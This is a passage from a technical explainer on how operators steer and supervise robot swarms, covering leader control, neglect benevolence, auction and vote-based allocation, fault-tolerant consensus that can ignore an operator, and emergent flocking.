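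When a planner works during the mission, its inputs also keep changing. An operator who knew every rule in HECTOR's planner still could not have predicted its twelfth plan without knowing which tasks would appear and when. Even small delays can change the outcome. When Wang and colleagues added delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds to the messages between robots chasing moving targets, some of the targets went to different robots, and the job took 41 seconds instead of 31. The robots in this hierarchical swarm divided the targets among themselves, so some of the unpredictability came from their local decisions.

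A centralised swarm can reasonably be called predictable if its robots have the right plan and can carry it out, and if the operator knows what could make the planner change it. These conditions are easier to check than the effects of hundreds of robots reacting to one another. The plan is also useful when the swarm doesn't behave as predicted, because software can compare each robot's actual position with its planned one. In Melbourne, such software flagged 45 drones within 15 seconds of the first take-off. The operator of a flock without planned positions would need another way to tell a fault from a normal change of course.

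## Steering a swarm that has no central planner

An operator may want forty search drones to move 300 metres east. A decentralised swarm has no central list of paths to edit, so the operator can only change something the drones react to, such as a rule, a neighbour or a mark on their maps. The group's movement depends on how the drones react to the change and to one another.

Even a broadcast order can act indirectly. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), operators sent a single compass heading to forty simulated robots. Each robot misjudged the heading by a random amount, and every two seconds it turned towards the average of its own heading and its neighbours'. The robots in a connected group would eventually agree on a direction, but it usually differed slightly from the one the operator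 had chosen.

### Four ways to steer

The survey by Kolling and colleagues identifies four ways to steer a swarm. An operator can switch the robots' algorithm, change its parameters, drive selected leader robots, or alter the real or virtual environment.

An operator who switches algorithms picks a behaviour such as flocking or spreading out, and every robot that gets the command starts to follow the new rules. The message is short, so it can get through a poor radio link. The operator doesn't need to know the rules but must know how they will make the group behave in its current surroundings. This can be hard to predict even with only two options, though people can learn to do it. In one study in the survey, people chose between spreading a swarm out and gathering it at one point to cover as much as possible of an area with obstacles. They chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time at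 first, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and improved to 80 per cent over fifty trials.

An operator can keep the algorithm but change one of its parameters, such as how far each robot stays from its neighbours. The operator then has to know how that parameter affects the whole group, and the effect can be abrupt. In a model of animal groups by Couzin and colleagues (2002), widening the zone in which individuals align with one another can turn a loose cluster into a rotating ring, and then into a group that travels in one direction. The result also depends on what the group was doing before, so restoring the old setting may not restore the old behaviour. The survey found hardly any studies of operators changing parameters during a mission. One proposed system, which nobody had tested on users, let the operator set the "personality" of drones, including their conformity, which determined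 whether they accepted the operator's suggestions about where to look for targets.

An operator who steers through leaders drives one or a few robots and relies on the rest to react. The operator has to understand how a leader's influence spreads, and this depends on which robots can sense which others.

The operator can also place a virtual beacon or scent on the robots' maps. The robots keep their existing rules and react to the mark when they come near it. The operator's effort depends on the size of the area more than on the number of robots, and the survey mentions a simulation in which people used virtual scents to control up to 50,000. But a mark also affects robots that arrive later. An operator who attracts drones to a collapsed house has to work out which drones will pass close enough to detect the mark, and remove it once the search there is over.

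Operators often want only part of the swarm to respond, which makes all four methods harder to use. If half the drones spread out while the other half gather, those along the border react to neighbours that follow different rules. The survey predicts more of this interference when operators switch algorithms than when they use leaders, but without an experiment comparing the two.

### What a leader can make the others do

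A simple model shows what an operator can achieve by driving one robot. Each of the other robots, the followers, moves along a street towards the average position of the robots it can sense:

follower's speed = average position of its neighbours − its own position

With positions in metres and time in seconds, a follower 10 metres from that average moves at 10 metres a second and slows as it gets closer. Real robots would keep some distance from one another, but adding fixed spacings does not change the argument.

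Suppose the leader is in the middle and followers A and B can each sense only the leader. A's speed is the leader's position minus A's, and B's speed is the leader's position minus B's. Subtracting one from the other cancels the leader's position, so the gap between A and B shrinks at the same rate wherever the leader goes. A gap of 10 metres falls to 3.7 metres after one second and to half a metre after three. If A and B start at the same spot, the operator can never separate them.

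Now suppose the three robots form a chain in which A can sense both the leader and B, but B can sense only A. Because A reacts to the leader before B does, the operator can drive the leader so that A reaches the 10-metre mark and B reaches the 20-metre mark at the same moment. The followers will not stay there, because B is already moving back towards A.

Engineers call a network controllable if the leader can bring the followers to any combination of positions in this sense. Rahmani, Ji and colleagues proved in *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective* (2009) that a network is not controllable if it is symmetric around its leader, meaning that some followers could swap places without changing the pattern of links, as A and B could when the leader was between them. Adding a third follower that senses, and is sensed by, only A breaks the symmetry and makes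 that network controllable. However, some asymmetric networks are uncontrollable too.

This matters only when the operator wants to send A and B to separate streets. If all the robots are meant to go to the same place, A and B both end up at the leader's position in either network. The operator is unlikely to foresee the problem, because a map of the robots' positions does not show which robots sense which, and the links change as the robots move. Exact symmetry is probably rare because real robots differ slightly, but in a nearly symmetric network the leader might still have to make impractically large movements to separate two followers.

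### How long the others take to respond

Response time depends on the links too. Suppose the followers form a single chain behind the leader, all at the same spot, and the leader moves 100 metres away and stops. In the model above, the last follower covers 90 of those metres after:

| Followers in the chain | Time for the last one to cover 90 metres |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 seconds |
| 5 | 52 seconds |
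| 10 | 3 minutes 27 seconds |
| 20 | 13 minutes 45 seconds |

Doubling the length of a long chain roughly quadruples the wait, because each robot is pulled towards the one behind it as well as the one ahead. In the chain of twenty, the last robot has moved only about 2 metres after a minute. An operator watching it could easily conclude that the command had failed.

Rautela, Patil and colleagues (2024) note in *Minimum Time Consensus of a Multi-agent System under Fuel Constraints* that better-connected networks typically agree faster. If all twenty followers could sense only the leader, each would cover the 90 metres in 2.3 seconds. But such a network is highly symmetric, as is one in which every robot senses every other. This symmetry can make it impossible for an operator to separate the robots by moving one leader, even though the same links let the operator move the whole group quickly.

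The swarm can also respond faster if the robots recognise the leader, because they can then copy its heading and pass it on unchanged instead of averaging it with the other robots' headings. In a comparison in Sycara's *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2016), copying took 20 rounds of updates, while averaging took 4,000. But copying also passes on errors, so the copying swarm spread out significantly more when the robots had sensing errors. The survey reports that recognised leaders gave operators better control overall, but that averaging worked better when the sensing errors were large. An unrecognised leader may also have little influence in a swarm that filters out unusual robots.

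### Why it can help to wait

An operator who sees no response may send another command, which can make matters worse. In the flock that Walker and colleagues studied, every new heading brought back the robots' individual errors, and the robots needed several rounds of averaging to agree again. Operators who sent headings too often risked breaking up the flock. The researchers called the benefit of leaving a swarm alone until it has settled "neglect benevolence". The fan-out formula instead assumes that a robot's performance only gets worse while the operator ignores it.

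Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, formally defined neglect benevolence and devised a way to calculate the best time to give a command. Sycara explains the definition using a swarm heading for one goal, a command that redirects it to another, and a measure of success such as arrival time. The swarm's current state is neglect benevolent if giving the command now leads to a worse result than giving it later. A system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

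This can happen even with a single number. Suppose a value starts at 100 and moves towards a target of 0, at a speed equal to its distance from the target. The operator wants it to settle within 0.01 of 1. If the operator changes the target to 1 at once, the distance has to shrink from 99 to 0.01, which takes ln(99 ÷ 0.01), or about 9.2 time units. If the operator leaves the target at 0, the value reaches 1 after ln(100), or about 4.6 time units, and changing the target to 1 at that moment keeps it there.

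Waiting works because the value slows down as it approaches its target. At 1.01, it is still moving about a hundred times as fast towards 0 as it would towards 1. But the timing has to be good:

| Time when the operator changes the target | Value at that time | Time when the value settles near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 4.0 | 1.83 | 8.4 |
| 4.6 | 1.01 | 4.6 |
| 5.0 | 0.67 | 8.5 |
| 6.0 | 0.25 | 10.3 |

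An operator who is 0.4 time units late loses most of the benefit, and one who is 1.4 units late would have done better not to wait. Whether waiting helps also depends on the direction of the change. If the new target were -1, the value would never pass it on the way to 0, so any waiting would waste time.

Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems. Sycara states the result more broadly, for all stable linear systems whose rules do not change over time. The broader result means only that each such system has some states in which waiting helps. It also covers systems that are not swarms, like the single number above, so the effect cannot come solely from the lack of a central planner.

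A central planner can make timing much easier. It could send each robot straight to its new position at full speed and have it brake on arrival, so nobody has to wait for the robots to pass the right spot. Without a planner, the operator has to judge by eye when they will pass it, or use software that works this out from the robots' rules and positions.

Waiting to give a command can make a large difference in simulated swarms. In one of Sycara's examples, robots in a room were moving into one formation when the operator wanted another. The best time to give the command was 20.6 seconds after the start, and 10.0 seconds was too early. In another, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the new goal, but all of them arrived when the command came later. Thome (2014), in a student poster also called *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, demonstrated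 the effect with small wheeled robots that changed from a square to a line.

### Can people judge the right moment?

The evidence that people control swarms better when they wait is weaker than the theoretical case for it. Walker and colleagues had 21 people guide the forty robots around a 100-metre square with forty targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the flock had to stay together. Each person searched under three conditions: without a radio delay, with the 10-second delay that Walker's dissertation also describes, and with that delay plus the forecast display.

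| | No delay | Delay | Delay with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the flock | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

With the delay, people sent fewer commands and the flock was better connected, which Walker and colleagues take as support for neglect benevolence. But people also found fewer targets, so the experiment does not show that waiting improved their results. People had not chosen to wait, so the delay may also have affected the flock in other ways. The later survey makes a stronger claim about this work, that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse.

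Operators could also tell the robots to keep between 1.5 and 3 metres from their neighbours. The researchers divided the searches into three groups by how often people gave this spacing command after a heading command. The flock was best connected in the group where people used the spacing command most, but it also strayed further from the intended direction. Where people used the command least, 74 per cent of headings led the robots to agree on a direction, but the flock covered less ground. The number of targets found did not differ between the groups, so people could succeed either by keeping the flock together or by letting it settle on a direction, though they could not fully do both.

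In a later experiment that tested timing more directly, *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) asked people to watch a swarm move into one formation and choose when to send it to another. People learned to approximate the best time, and they did better with a display that showed the values the robots had to agree on. This is encouraging, but participants could practise the same kind of change repeatedly, whereas an operator in a flooded town might have to time a command correctly on the first attempt.

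Software could help operators time their commands. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating neglect benevolence from the time since the last command, how accurately the swarm is heading in the intended direction and how well it holds together. In *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, Li, Nam and colleagues place a program between the operator and the swarm to put behaviours in the best order. A timing aid should probably let the operator override its advice, because a command to abort may be too urgent to wait for the swarm to settle.

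### Selecting robots or placing beacons

Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, compared two ways of directing part of a swarm in a simulated foraging task. Operators could select a group of robots and give it one of seven behaviours, or place beacons that triggered the same behaviours in nearby robots. According to the later survey, untrained operators did better when they selected robots, and the two methods led to significantly different strategies.

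One likely reason is that an operator who selects robots knows which ones will respond, while a beacon affects whichever robots come within range. The beacon's instruction therefore lasts longer, but its effect is harder to picture. The result may not hold for experienced operators, since according to the survey, beacons might work well with training. Selection also requires a radio link to the chosen robots and a display that shows where they are. A beacon could be more useful if the operator expects to lose contact and wants every drone that later reaches a certain bridge to turn back.

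### Steering with a robot sheepdog

Operators can also influence a group whose members take no commands. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* is partly about groups that nobody can program, such as birds near an airport. In the experiment, 24 people in virtual reality used a robot sheepdog to drive 25 simulated flock members into a pen. The members kept their distance from one another, matched their neighbours' movements and stayed close to the group. They also moved away from the dog if it came within a certain range, more strongly the closer it was.

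People either steered the dog with a joystick or used four commands: circle left, circle right, drive and stop. The software calculated an outline around the flock and used it to guide the dog. On "drive", for example, the dog moved to the side of the flock away from the pen and kept adjusting its position as the flock moved. In 90 seconds, people penned an average of about 20 flock members with the commands and about 10 with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the commands, at 9.66 against 11.87 on a 21-point scale.

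The paper suggests that the commands worked better with loose flocks, but its statistical test gave no clear evidence that their advantage depended on how tightly the flock held together. The paper also compared two ways of controlling the dog, so it does not show whether a dog works better than broadcasting commands to robots that can receive them.

The commands probably helped because they spared people much of the spatial reasoning that steering by hand requires. People still had to decide when to circle and when to drive. "Stop" halted only the dog, and any flock members near it could keep moving away. The software needed the position of every member, and the researchers assumed that it could detect them all. A single straggler could shift the calculated centre of the flock, so they had the software ignore groups of fewer than three.

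Although the commands produced better results, only 14 people preferred them, while ten preferred the joystick. Fourteen also wanted a mixture of the two, with manual control for situations such as the flock splitting. One participant asked for several dogs, so that some could round up groups that had broken away.

### Giving orders in words

An operator might prefer to say "search the east bank" and let software choose the method. The software would still have to turn those words into a new behaviour, a parameter setting, a leader's movement or a mark on the map. Language models could make it much easier for operators to express what they want, but the robots would respond to the resulting command as before.

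SwarmChat, the interface by Eumi and colleagues, sends each command to a single robot and is still far from steering a swarm as a whole. The user enters keywords such as "move", "forward" and "patrol", and the system suggests four phrases, such as "Move forward and patrol the area". The user picks a phrase or writes another, then chooses one of three robots to receive it. The other two ignore the message. The interface helps the user word the command, but the user still has to work out how that robot's movement will affect the others.

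The wording of the system's records can also obscure what the software did. When a user entered "run right" in one test, the part of SwarmChat that identifies the user's intention recorded "Patrol mode activated" and another part suggested "Patrol area", but the planner still passed on the original command. The records list the user's satisfaction as "medium", but the software calculates this rating with a formula. Eumi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed keyword rules used to identify intention may cope poorly with ambiguous commands. A current language model would probably understand "run right" easily.

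Even if a swarm understood spoken commands perfectly, they would take just as long to reach the end of a long chain, and a leader still could not separate two followers in a symmetric network. An operator who says "go east", then "a little further north", then "no, east again" could break up a flock just as easily as one who clicks on a map. Speech might make this problem worse, because sending another command takes so little effort.

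More capable software could make the operator's control less indirect. It could simulate how the swarm would react to a command, choose a suitable leader or beacon, and send the command at the right moment. To do this well, it would need current data on the whole group and a good model of the robots' rules. It would then do part of a central planner's job, though each robot would still choose its own movements.

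The operator would also need to know what the software had done. Status reports from single robots, like those in SwarmChat, are not enough, because every robot in a flock may have received the order while the group still goes to the wrong place. After an order to search the east bank, it would be more useful for the software to report that it has placed a beacon there and that most of the drones should arrive within six minutes. If most of them are still west of the river after ten minutes, the operator has a reason to look for a fault before sending another order.

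## Swarms that decide by vote or auction

Robots in a consensus swarm vote or bid to reach an explicit decision, which an operator could in principle read and influence. But the robots reach that decision through messages to each other, and the operator may learn what it is only when they act on it.

### Dividing three streets by auction

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two auction methods. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes one of them as still a widely adopted baseline. In the simpler method, each robot takes one task at a time and repeats two steps. First, it bids on the best task for which it can beat every bid it knows of. Then it compares its list of winning bids with its neighbours' lists and keeps the best bid for each task. If it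 has lost its task, it bids again.

Suppose robots A, B and C are spread along a river and have to search Mill Street, Church Street and the quay. Each robot bids its flying time in minutes, and the lowest bid wins.

| Robot | Mill Street | Church Street | Quay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 14 |

A and B both bid on Mill Street, and C bids on Church Street. When they compare lists, A's bid of 2 beats B's 3, so B drops Mill Street. B cannot beat C's bid of 4 for Church Street, so B takes the quay. Each place now has one robot, and the last robots arrive after four minutes.

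Now suppose A's bid takes three minutes to reach B, and the robots set off without waiting. B flies to Mill Street, where A is already searching, and nobody flies to the quay. When the bid arrives, B is three minutes from Church Street and seven from the quay. C is only one minute from Church Street, but the robots' lists still show the 4 that C bid before leaving. B's new bid of 3 beats it, so C turns round and flies 11 minutes to the quay. C arrives 14 minutes after setting off, whereas B would have arrived after four under the original allocation. If C had kept its bid up to date, C would have kept Church Street and B would have reached the quay after ten minutes. If all three had waited on the ground, the late message would only have delayed the original allocation.

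Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about how robots score tasks, the bidding ends with no two robots holding the same task. But a robot that starts work before the bidding ends may be following an allocation that will change. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes a version in which each robot keeps checking that it still has the winning bid for its task. This would shorten the time that two robots spend on the same street, but a robot cannot take account of a bid it has not yet received.

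In more elaborate auctions, each robot bids for an ordered list of tasks. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) tests an auction in which a robot that loses a task also gives up every later task on its list, because it calculated those bids assuming it would do the lost task first. An operator of such a swarm who closes one street could therefore reopen the bidding for several others.

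Lott and Honary also tested how often different methods reach a stable allocation. Four simulated robots stayed still and exchanged messages for up to 500 rounds to divide ten targets between them. Even when every message arrived, all five methods settled in only 68 of 100 layouts. As more messages were lost, three methods, including the auction with lists, sometimes failed to settle or to assign each target to exactly one robot.

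The other two methods always settled, and both rely on robots working out one another's choices. In one, each robot predicts what its neighbours will do and checks the predictions against their messages. In the other, every robot runs the same calculation on the same data and sends no bids. Lost messages could not affect that method here, because all the robots started with a complete list of targets and positions. But in a flooded town, robots with different maps would calculate different plans.

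### Choosing one site by recruitment

Sometimes the whole group has to choose one option, such as a new base. *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?* (2019) reviews this "best-of-n" problem, where n is the number of options. Many solutions imitate honeybees, whose scouts inspect possible nests and return to recruit other bees to the ones they favour.

Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, simulated a swarm of drones choosing a new base. Some drones explore and report the sites they find to a hub, the swarm's current base, where they recruit undecided drones and get supporters of rival sites to abandon them. Supporters also fly back to recheck their site and are more likely to drop it if it is poor. When a drone receives 15 messages in a row in favour of the same site, it treats the site as having a quorum, meaning enough support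 to be chosen. The drone then commits to the site and converts other drones it meets. After further exchanges, the swarm moves there.

The chance that supporters recruit an undecided drone depends on the site's value and how many supporters it has:

chance of recruitment = value × supporters ÷ size of the swarm

Suppose the best site has a value of 1.0 and 20 supporters in a swarm of 200, which gives it a chance of 0.10. A nearby site with a value of 0.7 but 40 supporters has a chance of 0.14, so the worse site gains support faster. This can easily happen because drones find and check nearby sites sooner. Cody and colleagues corrected for this partly by multiplying the chance by the site's distance relative to the shortest possible distance. If the best site is 350 metres away and the other is at the minimum of 150 metres, the chances become 0.23 for the best site and 0.14 for the other.

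Drones can commit suddenly. If 70 per cent of the messages a drone receives favour one site, and the messages are independent, the chance that 15 in a row favour it is about 0.5 per cent. At 90 per cent, the chance is about 21 per cent. An operator might therefore see support grow gradually for several minutes before the drones commit in quick succession.

### No decision to read, and a narrow time to intervene

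A central planner always has a single task list, even if it is a bad one, but in an auction each robot has its own list, and the lists may disagree until the bidding ends. In the three-robot example, B would have reported for three minutes that it had won Mill Street. To find out whether an allocation was complete, Lott and Honary added an observer to their simulation with access to every robot's route. They counted an allocation as stable only after it had stayed the same for several rounds. The operator of a real swarm has no such observer unless designers build one.

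An operator who sees two sites with nearly equal support also cannot easily tell whether the swarm needs more time or will never agree without help. Kelly (2025), in *Self-organised Communication-aware Control Structures for Robot Swarms*, simulated collective choices in places with radio dead zones and counted how many runs ended in the right choice, the wrong choice or no agreement. Robots agreed faster when they took the dead zones into account, but this does not remove the operator's uncertainty.

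Timing matters even if the operator knows which site is best. Suppose the operator wants the swarm to choose a school because it has a generator, which the drones cannot sense. The operator gets ten drones to support the school early on, but each time they revisit it, they measure a mediocre site. If a quarter of the remaining supporters drop it after each visit and they recruit nobody, only about three are left after four visits. If the operator waits until the swarm has begun to commit to another site, the committed drones may convert the ten instead. The operator has to act between these two points, which requires a good view of the swarm's progress.

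### Supervising four swarms at once

Cody and colleagues tested whether people could do this. Each of 28 participants supervised four swarms of 200 simulated drones. Every swarm had to find the best site within 500 metres, move there, and then choose again from its new base. A decision was easy if the best site was close to the base and difficult if poorer sites were closer.

Participants had three commands. "Investigate" made ten undecided drones support a site, and people could repeat it. "Abandon" told the swarm to ignore a site. "Decide" committed two drones to a site, and these then converted the others. This command worked only if at least 30 per cent of the swarm already supported that site.

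Participants used the original recruitment rule and the version corrected for distance. They also used a baseline in which the drones found and rated sites but did not recruit one another, so the operator had to build support. For comparison, Cody and colleagues ran both recruitment rules without an operator.

| | Right choices | Right choices when difficult | Minutes per decision | Commands per minute, per decision |
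|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, no operator | 52% | 7% | 2.5 | – |
| Original rule, operator | 79% | 56% | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| Corrected rule, no operator | 75% | 64% | 4.8 | – |
| Corrected rule, operator | 88% | 81% | 4.0 | 0.66 |
| No recruitment, operator | 93% | 88% | 5.3 | 1.33 |

Operators improved accuracy most where the swarm was most biased. In difficult decisions, people who sent more "investigate" commands tended to get better results under the original rule (a correlation of 0.62), but not under the corrected one. The corrected rule therefore left operators with less to put right. They also overruled the swarm less often, making it abandon a site that already had at least 10 per cent support about twice in twelve decisions, compared with five times under the original rule.

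The baseline was not significantly more accurate than the corrected rule with an operator, although everyone used it last, when they had the most practice. It also took over a minute longer per decision and required twice as many commands per minute. So letting the drones recruit one another mainly saved the operator time and effort.

The task was easier for operators than a real mission would be. All the drones kept returning to a hub, where the interface could read which sites they supported and deliver commands. Robots that vote while spread across a town have no such meeting place. The participants also judged sites by the values the drones reported, so the experiment did not test an operator who knows something the drones cannot sense, like the generator at the school.

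### What the operators saw

Participants in that experiment saw each swarm as a box with four squares, not as individual drones. The squares stood for drones that were undecided, in favour of a site, committed or on the move, and each grew brighter as more drones were in that state. Each site was also a box, which showed its value and support by brightness, and a click brought up exact numbers. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared these results with those of 28 other people, who saw all 800 drones on the map.

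| Corrected rule, with an operator | Every drone | Summary boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices | 75% | 88% |
| Right choices when difficult | 66% | 81% |
| Minutes per decision | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 65% | 90% |

The two groups came from different universities, so the display may not explain the whole difference. But summaries plausibly help here, because an operator needs to know how many drones support each site, which is hard to judge from 800 moving dots. In Walker's study of forecasting where a swarm would move, summaries did no better than showing every robot.

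The summary boxes did not prevent serious mistakes. People who used them abandoned the best site in 44 per cent of cases on average, compared with 32 per cent for the other group, though this difference was not statistically significant. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that the brightness of the boxes did not make the best site stand out enough.

Some drones also got lost when their hub moved. Drones received orders only inside the hub, so a lost drone could miss an "abandon" order and keep exploring the site. The screen then still showed some support for the site, and the operator could not tell whether a few drones had missed the order or the whole swarm had not acted on it. This may be why some operators repeated the command unnecessarily. For a few, repeats made up as much as a quarter of their "abandon" commands.

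A further analysis, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), found that, with the summary boxes, people correctly answered 90 per cent of questions about what would happen next when the drones recruited one another, but only 77 per cent when the operator had to build support. Surprisingly, the more autonomous swarms seemed easier to predict. This may be because growing support tends to keep growing, whereas in the baseline what happened next depended on an operator who had four swarms to look after. However, each trial included only three prediction questions.

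Under the corrected rule, operators with the summary boxes issued "decide" an average of 39 seconds after a swarm had reached 30 per cent support. After that command, they could no longer influence the swarm's choice. A real swarm would need an emergency command in case the operator soon afterwards discovered a danger at the site, such as a fire.

### When fault tolerance filters out the operator

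Robots can also reach agreement by averaging numbers, but a single faulty robot can then mislead the group. LeBlanc and colleagues introduced a widely studied safeguard in 2013, in which each robot ignores extreme values. Designers choose the number of faulty robots, F, that the group should tolerate. As *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) sets out, each robot sorts its neighbours' numbers, discards up to F of the highest above its own and up to F of the lowest below it, and averages the rest with its own. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) explains that if the robots have enough links to one another, the group settles within the range of the working robots' starting numbers, even with F faulty robots.

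Suppose seven robots have to agree on a height at which to search, and each can receive messages from all the others. Six propose 30, 32, 34, 36, 38 and 40 metres. The operator knows of a crane 45 metres high that the robots cannot detect in the fog, and makes the seventh robot keep proposing 60 metres.

If the other six robots repeatedly average all seven numbers, they slowly move towards the operator's 60 metres. Their average starts at 35 metres, and its distance from 60 shrinks by a seventh each round. It reaches about 55 metres after ten rounds and about 59 after twenty. An unrecognised leader influences a flock in the same way.

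Now suppose the robots tolerate one faulty member. Because 60 is always the highest number, all six robots discard it. They settle at 36 metres, as they would if the operator asked for 41 metres or 400. Without the seventh robot, they would have settled at 35. The operator gains one metre because the robots discard the 60 instead of the 40.

If the operator keeps two of the seven robots at 60, the other five each discard one 60 and count the other, and the group rises to 60. Controlling a second robot therefore takes the operator from almost no influence to complete influence. But two robots stuck at 60 by a fault would have the same effect, because the rule uses only the numbers and cannot distinguish faulty robots from the operator's.

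*Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) calls a robot non-cooperative if it shares values other than those the consensus rule gives. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) calls a robot misbehaving if it does not follow the update rule. Neither definition makes an exception for a robot that keeps a value because a person told it to. The Voronoi paper also defines a "safe" result as one between the cooperative robots' lowest and highest starting values, so 36 metres is safe and 60 metres is not, although a robot at 36 metres could hit the crane. This safeguard works well when a few robots are wrong. But the robots most need a person to correct them when they all miss the same thing, and the right answer may then lie outside the range of their starting values.

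Robots that never change their opinion can be useful even without an operator. Cody and colleagues cite research in which a few of these "stubborn" robots improved a swarm's choices when the best option changed during the decision. A safeguard that stopped them from influencing the others could make the swarm slower to detect the change.

Some swarms instead have robots rate one another's reliability. According to *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, at least F + 1 cooperative robots must give a misbehaving robot a low rating before its influence disappears, and the number of ratings the robots must agree on grows with the swarm. For an operator, low ratings could be worse than having one number discarded, because if the seventh robot received them for holding to 60 metres, the others might also ignore its later warnings.

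### Getting the operator's order through

Designers could let the operator sign orders digitally, so that any robot can check who sent them. The robots would then obey a signed order for 60 metres instead of averaging it with their own numbers. This would solve the problem in the example, but anyone who obtained the signing key could command the whole swarm. The swarm would depend on the key much as a centralised swarm depends on its planner. The robots would also stop filtering out the operator's mistakes. An operator who typed 6 instead of 60 would send all seven robots down to 6 metres, unless each robot had a minimum height that a signed order could not override.

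A separate channel would let the operator broadcast to every robot without relying on its neighbours, but the broadcast might reach only some of them. Suppose the seven robots have agreed on 35 metres and three receive the order for 60. If all seven then go back to discarding and averaging, they settle at 45 metres, the height of the crane. It would be better for the three to hold on to 60, because the rule ignores fewer than three robots, so the other four would follow. Even then, a broadcast that reached only one robot would achieve nothing.

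The robots could also count the operator's number as several votes. If six robots average 35 metres and the operator's 60 counts as four votes, the average is 45. Five votes would raise it to just over 46 metres, just enough to clear the crane. In a swarm of 200, the same four votes would raise the average by only half a metre, so designers would have to adjust the weight to the size of the swarm. A vote heavy enough to win every time is a command, and if a faulty robot garbled the operator's number while relaying it, the wrong number would carry the same weight.

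Another proposal is to record the robots' messages in a blockchain, a shared record that many computers copy and extend under an agreed rule, so that no single computer can easily alter it. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* cites a survey of such work in robotics, including swarms. An operator might be able to read the recorded bids and votes while the swarm is still deciding, and the blockchain could store signed orders alongside the robots' votes. But robots that lose contact with the group would have outdated copies, and a record of who sent a number does not show whether the number is right. Designers would still have to decide whether the operator can outvote the robots.

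## Predicting and testing emergent behaviour

Engineers have to predict an emergent swarm's behaviour from the rules each robot follows and the conditions it will meet, because the robots never make a group decision that an operator could look up. A formula is enough for some rules, but for others the engineers have to run the swarm, or a simulation of it, and see what happens.

### What emergence is

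Reynolds (1987) simulated a flock of birds in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* so that animators would not have to script each bird's path. SIGGRAPH's summary of the paper, which has the same title, lists the three rules that each simulated bird follows, in order of priority: avoid collisions with neighbours and obstacles, match the neighbours' speed and direction, and stay close to them.

Suppose forty drones follow these rules and come to a tower block. They might all pass it on the same side, or split and fly round both sides. If the two groups lose sight of each other, no rule brings them back together, because each drone responds only to the drones near it. Flocking and splitting are both examples of emergence, group behaviour that arises from interactions between robots and that no single robot's program contains.

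In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a stricter definition. He called a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. The large-scale state might be that the flock has split. The external conditions include the drones' starting positions, every gust of wind and the result of every random choice. A simulation works out each drone's moves one at a time, so looking twice as far ahead takes roughly twice the work. A faster computer would finish sooner but would still have to work through every step.

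Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells grows irregularly for 1,103 steps and then stabilises. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find this out was to run the simulation. Bedau concedes that there is usually no proof that a system's behaviour can't be predicted without simulating it, so most claims of weak emergence rest on experience.

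Some group behaviour is emergent in the ordinary sense but not in Bedau's. For example, when followers gather around a leader in the simple model described earlier, a formula gives the distance between them at any later time. Conversely, it may be impossible to derive a centralised swarm's plan without running the planner. The operator can then read the plan before the robots carry it out, whereas an emergent swarm produces no plan.

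Emergence is distinct from randomness, complexity and autonomy, though it is easily confused with them. The Game of Life produces emergent patterns from rules that involve no chance, and a lone robot that picks its headings at random has no group behaviour. Five hundred light-show drones can form a complicated picture, but the picture follows directly from their waypoints. A single robot exploring a cave may be highly autonomous without emergence, while a flock's motion can be emergent even if the flock needs the operator's permission to enter each new area.

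### When a little more noise breaks up the flock

*Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, 1995) reduced flocking to a single rule. Simulated particles all move at the same constant speed. At every step, each one takes the average heading of the particles within a certain radius, including itself, and adds a random error. The paper measures order by dividing the speed of the group as a whole by the speed of a single particle. The result is 1 if all the particles move the same way and close to 0 if their headings are random.

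When the errors were small and the particles crowded enough, the whole group moved in one direction. Above a certain level of error, the group had no overall movement. For one fairly sparse group, the researchers put this threshold at errors of up to about 83 degrees either way, so the flock could tolerate very poor steering. But order fell steeply near the threshold. By their formula, a group 1 per cent below the threshold has about a third as much order as a group 10 per cent below it, and this remaining order disappears over the final 1 per cent.

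An operator could therefore watch a flock fly well as its compass errors slowly grew, then lose its direction after one more small increase. The threshold also depends on how crowded the group is. If the operator tells the drones to spread out, each has fewer neighbours to average with, and the flock may lose its direction even though every drone works as well as before.

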